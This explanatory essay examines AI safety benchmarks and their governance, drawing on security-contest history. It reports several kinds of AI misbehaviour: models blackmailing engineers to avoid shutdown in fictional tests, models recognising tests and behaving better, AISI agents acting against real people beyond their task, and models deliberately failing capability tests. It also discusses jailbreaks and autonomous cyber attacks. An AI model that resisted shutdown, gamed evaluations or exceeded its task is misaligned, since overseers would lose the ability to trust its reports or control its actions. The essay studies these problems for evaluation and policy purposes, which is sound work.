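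Both results can be true because the situations differ. But the models rank in opposite order in the two results, and anyone who had read only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. A designer can avoid part of this confusion by naming the score after the situation, such as "exceeded its target on an impossible task", rather than after a virtue such as alignment.

### Data that developers can train on

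In the 2021 ASVspoof contest, teams tuned their systems for six weeks against one test set and then did badly on the next. MLCommons, an industry consortium, faced a similar risk in its safety benchmarks. The first, from 2024, followed much of the best practice of the time. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the benchmark's makers still found problems that would give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on its successor, which *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduces.

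AILuminate sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, and a set of other models classifies each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Developers can practise on public prompts, but MLCommons keeps the official ones hidden. Each product receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The project also continued to collect ways the benchmark could fail, including some with no known remedy.

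Hidden prompts prevent a developer from memorising answers, but the developer can still train a model on thousands of similar prompts. Whether that training makes the model safer in general is an empirical question, which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) answered for one conduct benchmark in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the behaviour with three honeypots, tests that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first generated thousands of dilemmas much like the tests, kept the transcripts in which the model resisted, and trained on those. Later they changed the model's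 explanations of its actions in the transcripts, and finally the situation.

| Added training data | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, in which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | 85 million | about 1% |
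| Advice to people who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows tie on the honeypots but differ on a broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the training data. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Training on the advice dialogues, in which the model never faces a temptation itself, gave the best overall audit result with about 1/28 of the data.

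The same thing happened in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on near-copies of the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in the training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They still think it is reasonable for fixing a narrow fault, such as a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

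The method also has limits. In the last step of preparing the advice dialogues, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour on the honeypots rose back to 19%. The study also covers one company's smaller models, and that company wrote the training data, the honeypots and the audit. Kutasov and colleagues say that a later model's score of 0% is no guarantee outside the situations they tested.

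Benchmark designers should keep at least one test that resembles nothing in the training data and publish its result beside the main score. The ASVspoof 5 organisers did much the same when they ran the leading systems on other datasets. Such a test loses its value as soon as developers start training for it, so designers need to replace it from time to time.

### A network without defenders

The spam in the TREC contests could not adapt to the filter. In a dangerous-capability test, the model is the attacker, and the defence usually does not adapt to it. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a complete attack. It has acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

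AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges deliberately included a weak path for models to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to see whether a model could break into a carefully designed network that had no deliberate weak path. Each model started on a single machine with access to the network but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers.

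| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), whose title refers to the fastest run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not observed on its earlier ranges.

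In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the conditions that made the attack easier. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team or incident responders. AISI had turned off one Windows defence that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. On the other hand, AISI gave the models no human help, and it expects that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their results.

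A success rate of 100% for both Astra models also conceals a difference that defenders would care about. Suppose a security team has a chance $h$ of noticing and expelling the intruder in each hour. The chance that an attack lasting $t$ hours goes unnoticed is

$$P(\text{unnoticed})=(1-h)^{t}$$

If $h$ were 5%, an invented figure, GPT-6.2 Astra would complete its median run unnoticed about 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 11%. Real detection is less regular, since some steps are easier to detect than others and some companies have nobody watching at night. But the calculation shows how a benchmark without defenders can give two quite different attackers the same score.

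Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that these models can work out an attack on a well-built network by themselves, but weak evidence about how many real companies such an attack would succeed against. Most organisations also use cloud services, which the range didn't include, and have real users and old equipment, which can make an attack easier or harder. A range with an active defender, human or automated, would give better evidence about real companies. The score could then be how far the model gets before the defender stops it.

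Refusal tests involve a more familiar kind of attacker, a user who tries to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies the model, reports results for a fixed set of jailbreaks separately from results for attacks that unfold over several messages. The separation is useful because a fixed set measures only resistance to known jailbreaks, while attacks over several messages are closer to deployment, where an attacker can read a refusal and try again.

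### Thresholds and second attempts

T45's spoof detector had the lowest minimum cost in its category at ASVspoof 5 and accepted every fake at the preset threshold. Language models have no visible score to set a threshold on, but developers decide how suspicious a request must be before the model refuses it. When OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, it moved their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. According to Mowshowitz, this partly solved the problem.

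Making a model refuse more requests usually makes it refuse more harmless ones too, so OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra covers both kinds of error. The test used difficult requests taken from real use and from red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answered unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Changing only how readily a model refuses can't produce both improvements, so this result is better evidence of progress than a higher refusal rate would be.

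AILuminate's middle grades compare a product with a set of reference models, so a customer can use them to tell which of two chatbots is safer but not whether either is safe enough. The top grade sets an absolute standard of fewer than 1 unacceptable answer in 1,000. That is strict for a single bad question, but someone can run a script that asks 1,000 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable answer at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A benchmark could report the chance of success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

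In tests for dangerous capabilities, the worse error is to class a dangerous model as harmless. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, because it refused, or because the tester gave it poor tools. Testers can allow for refusals by counting them as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The easy conditions on Zero Energy are defensible for the same reason, as long as readers treat the result as an upper limit too. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's label for a very dangerous level of skill.

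### How long a test stays hard

Malware detectors lose accuracy within a couple of years as malware changes. Capability benchmarks also become less useful over time, because the models they test improve. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a newer range, Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time the institute tried them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it to last a lot longer.

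Once every run succeeds, the success rate can't register further improvement, just as the spam contest of 2007 ran out of errors to measure. Time and cost per solved run still can, as the two Astra models show. A designer can also include tasks that no current model can do. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, did so in a set of challenges on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

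| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, help correct the impression left by the perfect score on Zero Energy, and the top level is still hard enough to measure improvement in the next model. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which shows that difficulty is hard to judge in advance.

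Published tests also age because later models may be trained on text that describes them. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Designers will find that precaution hard to repeat with newer models, because the scenario is now well known.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Few security contests' results were ever compared with real use, but researchers in biology have made an unusually direct comparison of this kind. Language models outperform experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and people worry that a novice with such a model could make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help novices do laboratory work.

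The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessing the samples did not know which group they came from.

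| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the models did seem to help people get started and get further. At 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the group with models had reached that point. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

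The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a dramatic effect from those models unlikely, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert can tell when an answer is wrong. The participants often couldn't, and models frequently gave them incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Four in ten participants with access to models never showed a model a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

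The written tests may therefore predict fairly well how much a model helps a trained biologist but overstate how much it helps a novice, so benchmark designers should specify which group their results apply to. The trial is also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate because both the models and people's skill with them are changing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

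An eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people is too expensive to repeat for every model. It would be cheaper to run such a trial occasionally and use it to learn which written tests predict the result. Recording the intermediate steps, as this trial did, yields much more information from each participant when few people finish.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model can detect that its situation looks like a test, whereas a spam filter processes a contest's messages exactly as it processes a customer's. Nothing in the security record prepares benchmark designers for this difference.

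*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected that researchers were testing it. One output read, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Anthropic had trained the model on near-copies of a honeypot test. That training may have led it to recognize tests, though no experiment has established the connection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, who considers the older model already highly aware, sometimes without saying so, concludes that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, but the trend is in the wrong direction. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other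 settings, and that readers should consider such results together with the findings on awareness.

A simple model shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share $m$ of real situations, recognises a test with probability $q$, and always behaves well when it does. The expected rate of misbehaviour in the test is

$$m_{\text{test}}=(1-q)\,m$$

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, a true rate of 10% looks like 1%. A perfect result suffers in the same way. When a model passes $n$ tests without a failure, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about $3/n$. With recognition, the limit becomes

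$$m<\frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

For 1,000 tests it rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the model always recognises the test, running more tests doesn't help. The main difficulty is that nobody knows $q$. Researchers can count the cases in which a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that it has.

A model that recognises a scenario as artificial can behave worse as well as better. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models took the blackmail scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in one such scenario had a name other than Claude. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

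One response is to build tests from real work. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulated deployment built on OpenAI's internal traffic for Codex, its coding agent. Models should find such tasks harder to distinguish from real use. But ordinary programming work rarely offers a chance to do serious harm, so the test may need an enormous number of cases to find one failure. Adding opportunities to misbehave would produce more failures but make the test look artificial again.

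### Defence, weapon and suspect

A spam filter only protects a mailbox, but a language model can defend a system, help attack one, or itself be suspected of misbehaving. The lessons from security contests don't apply equally to these three roles.

The lessons from shared tasks apply best when the model is the defence, as in refusal tests. False alarms correspond to refusing harmless requests, and misses to answering harmful ones. Attackers adapt here too, and the designer can use most of what spam and speech researchers learned about thresholds and hidden data. But the labels are less reliable. The recipient of a message can usually say whether it was spam, whereas the same question about a poison may come from a nurse or a murderer, and the correct response depends on who is asking. A model that sees only the text can't always get it right, and neither can the people who label the benchmark.

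When a model could be used as a weapon, a high score indicates more danger to the public, but it often benefits the developer. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra lists a 100% score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, among the model's achievements. The closest precedents are the CAPTCHA solvers and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where the skill of finding flaws was used for repair but could equally be used for attack. A public leaderboard for such skills gives researchers a reason to improve them, which is a good reason to measure them privately and publish less than a spam contest would, although this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

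The analogy between security shared tasks and AI safety benchmarks is weakest when a benchmark tests the system's own conduct. In the spam track, the threat came from outside the filter, and organisers could collect real spam in advance. A conduct test looks for misbehaviour by the system under test, such as blackmail, so its designer can't collect genuine attacks beforehand.

Live tests of AI agents can also hurt people, whereas tests on a recorded mailbox cannot. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs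 as they happened. Live data improved spam contests without this risk, but designers testing capable agents have to give up some realism to keep the agents from attacking real people.

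## What the record implies for the governance of AI safety benchmarks

Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the data, decides how many attempts each company gets and reads the results before anyone else. A well-designed test can still mislead the public if its owner publishes only the good scores or shows one company the answers.

### Who ran the security contests

The organisers of the security contests had very different stakes in the results.

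| Contest | Who held the answers | Who paid | Who saw results first | Who could retire the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST speaker evaluations | NIST | US government | NIST | NIST |
| ASVspoof 5 | Academics and company researchers | Mainly the organisers and contributors, with their labour | The organisers | The organisers, though old editions stay in use |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | Facebook | Facebook | Facebook | Facebook |
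| DARPA intrusion tests | Lincoln Laboratory | DARPA | Lincoln Laboratory | Nobody, once the data were public |

NIST had the fewest conflicts of interest because it did not sell speaker recognition systems, but its tests still did not measure security.

Facebook had the most obvious conflict of interest, since it had its own detector, yet it published results that made the entire field look weak. The team it disqualified could apparently appeal only to the organisers.

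The long use of the KDD Cup data showed that DARPA had lost control of a test it paid for. An organiser can withdraw support for a public dataset but can't stop people from publishing results on it.

### Who runs the AI safety tests

| Tester | Who holds the test | Who pays | Who sees results first | Who can retire the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The company | The company | The company | The company |
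| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | British government | The institute, often with the developer | The institute |
| US testing centre | The centre | US government | The government | The government |
| MLCommons | MLCommons | Its members, which include AI companies | MLCommons, often with the developer | MLCommons |
| METR, an independent evaluator | METR, partly using company data | Donors | METR and the company | METR |

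A company that tests its own model has the best access to it and the strongest reason to want a favorable result. The two government bodies don't have that commercial interest, but they depend on companies for access before a release, and governments have interests of their own.

The American centre shows how quickly independence can weaken. The administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

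In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The administration had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but if the metrics are also secret, outsiders cannot tell what a pass would mean.

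NIST has moved back towards its old role. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

Independent evaluators have a different problem because the evidence belongs to the company. METR spent part of autumn 2026 inside Anthropic, assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, though the table shows them which parts.

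Anthropic has since announced that it will embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will verify safety practices and report incidents. Using several organisations is an improvement because a company can pressure one evaluator more easily than several. The plan is still voluntary, and much will depend on who controls the redactions.

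### Twenty-seven private entries

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for general quality, not safety. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores $R$ so that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes.

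*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these votes and 243 models. It found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

The researchers measured the advantage by entering two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

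The identical copies' scores differ only by chance, and the expected gain from choosing the best one can be estimated from the margins of error. If a score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ identical entries will on average exceed the true score by $c_N\sigma$, where $c_N$ is 0.56 for two entries, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The published margins suggest a $\sigma$ of about 11 points. A company could therefore expect to gain about 6 points by submitting two identical entries and about 22 points by submitting 27, without improving its model. Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of any gain would have been real. Fresh votes after release would also remove the part due to chance.

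Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. It gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The two live experiments are better evidence.

A developer that enters more models also gets more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts and votes, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Singh and colleagues also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

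Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that a company doesn't treat others unfairly by submitting more tests. That would be a fair answer if everyone had known they could submit more tests and all the scores were public.

### The owner of the exam

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

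Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 that Epoch was holding back. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

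Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result from December. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power. Those differences could explain the lower score, but outsiders had no way to rule out a broken promise. Undisclosed access to a benchmark can cast doubt even on an honest score. The access mattered more than the money, and there would have been little to argue about if Epoch had announced the funding at the start and kept all the solutions to itself.

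### When a score triggers a duty

Every team in a security contest wants a high score, but a company has a reason to score low on a capability benchmark when a high score would oblige it to delay a model or add safeguards.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had met a set milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

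At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability $p_i$ to the token (word fragment) that actually comes next. The loss $L$ and the perplexity are

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower on both, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity.

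Pachocki argues that most of a model's abilities come from one simple process, pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures that process directly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. OpenAI also published its own figures, and competitors can see from them where it stands.

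Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and adds Anthropic's own, but finds three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out. The first is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan compares OpenAI models by a combined capability score:

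| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have left most of those years' progress unrestricted. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, though, so a limit adopted now would have much more effect.

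Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make the loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the crude example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability.

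A less obvious version is easy to construct. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 4 learns to assign a probability of one in a billion to a harmless kind of token that makes up 1% of the test text. Its loss rises from 1.39 to 1.58 and its perplexity to about 4.9, while its predictions for the other 99% don't change. An auditor might find the trick by reading the training code and data, or could train the model a little further to recover the hidden ability. Some changes would be harder to judge. For example, a new way of splitting text into tokens also changes the loss, but a company might have good reasons to adopt it.

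The third objection is that a rule limiting only pretraining will lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection seems the most serious of the three, because even a company that followed the rule honestly would have a reason to shift toward reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

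They support the proposal anyway, because a delay gives people more time even if companies catch up later, auditors would probably notice flagrant gaming, and the companies could amend a standard once they had one. They also want limits on better training methods, since a company could otherwise stockpile improvements and use them all when the limit moved. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity in the blog's collection of reactions, prefers a limit based on perplexity to one based on computing power alone, because much of the progress in AI research comes from using that power more efficiently.

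Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he never proposed using it alone. Kaplan would track it alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But these additional measures also have weaknesses. A model can deliberately fail a capability test, and most of the data on a company's research speed is available only to that company.

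Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues believe a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, but they point out that Pachocki names nobody to judge compliance. The lack of a judge is the larger gap, since two competitors are unlikely to accept each other's verdict on what counts as gaming.

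Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set a useful standard for any such rule. The rule should still work when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. They would rather restrict some harmless work than allow dangerous work. A perplexity limit without an auditor fails the first requirement.

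### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and at what thresholds they act. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. But developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

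Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape control is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law does not require anyone to compare how models behave in tests with how they behave in real use. The office will publish incident reports only in anonymous, combined form, so researchers won't be able to match an incident with the test that should have predicted it.

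New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Faster reports help in an emergency but don't improve the safety tests.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company skipped or misreported its own tests. But if auditors check only whether the company followed its framework, they could approve it even if its tests have no predictive value.

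The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to compare test results with real use. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models agree to run rigorous evaluations, use independent evaluators with some exceptions, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if something undermines its conclusions, such as a serious incident or near miss. An incident can therefore lead a developer to reconsider whether its tests were right. But the code doesn't include a measure of how well tests predicted events after release, and a developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, can choose another way to comply with the Act.

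At the federal level, the United States has only voluntary commitments on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord includes internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and the White House is considering making it binding. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

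### Rules for running a benchmark

The easiest reform is to disclose every attempt. Singh and colleagues would forbid companies to withdraw a score after submission and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. In safety testing, the same rules would stop a company from testing ten versions and publishing only the luckiest result. But companies that fear embarrassment may then test less during development, when a bad result is most useful. As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could log every run and publish the number of attempts and the range of scores, leaving out details that would help competitors.

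Hidden tests run by a third party prevent developers from training on the questions. But they require the evaluator to have secure computers and early access to the model, and they also hide the evaluator's mistakes. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Researchers could find these errors because anyone can read the test.

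The evaluator may have conflicts of interest too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also grade those developers' models on secret questions. Even without favouritism, a model trained on data from a firm's annotators may do better when the same annotators judge it.

The objection that outsiders can't check a secret test is serious, and the available remedies only partly meet it. Before testing, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the question file that would change if anyone altered a question. When it retires the test, it can release the file so that anyone can confirm these were the original questions and look for errors. Until then, a second organisation can rerun a random sample. But the public would still be checking last year's test while relying on this year's, and evaluators can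 never safely release some questions, such as those about making a virus, so the second organisation would be the only check on those.

Every test should also have an expiry date. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, not far below the ceiling of about 93% that the faulty questions impose. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. Nobody had planned the test's retirement, and if a law had specified MMLU, evaluators would have had to keep using it. A law should therefore name the body that chooses the test, rather than the test itself. Changing tests breaks the record, but the evaluator can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while.

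Using incidents to revise tests would fill the gap that most of these laws leave. Suppose a company's tests predict one serious failure in 100,000 work sessions, and customers run 10 million sessions. The company should expect about 100 failures. If it receives 400 reports, the true failure rate is at least four times the predicted rate, and the company can use the reported cases to find situations the test left out. If it receives 20, the predicted rate may have been too high, or customers may not have noticed the other 80 failures. Banks have the same difficulty counting missed attacks. To count the failures customers miss, companies would have to search a random sample of sessions instead of relying on complaints, which costs money and intrudes on customers' privacy.

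Separate funding is the hardest rule to get right. A fee on all large developers, paid into a common fund, would keep any one of them from controlling the benchmark. It would not protect the evaluator from the government that administers the fund, as the American centre's recent history shows, so the fund would need a fixed term and a legal duty to publish. Similarly, if developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds too much may lose the contract. A state could assign auditors from an approved pool and pay them from the common fund, but the assigned auditor would sometimes need months to learn how a company's systems work.
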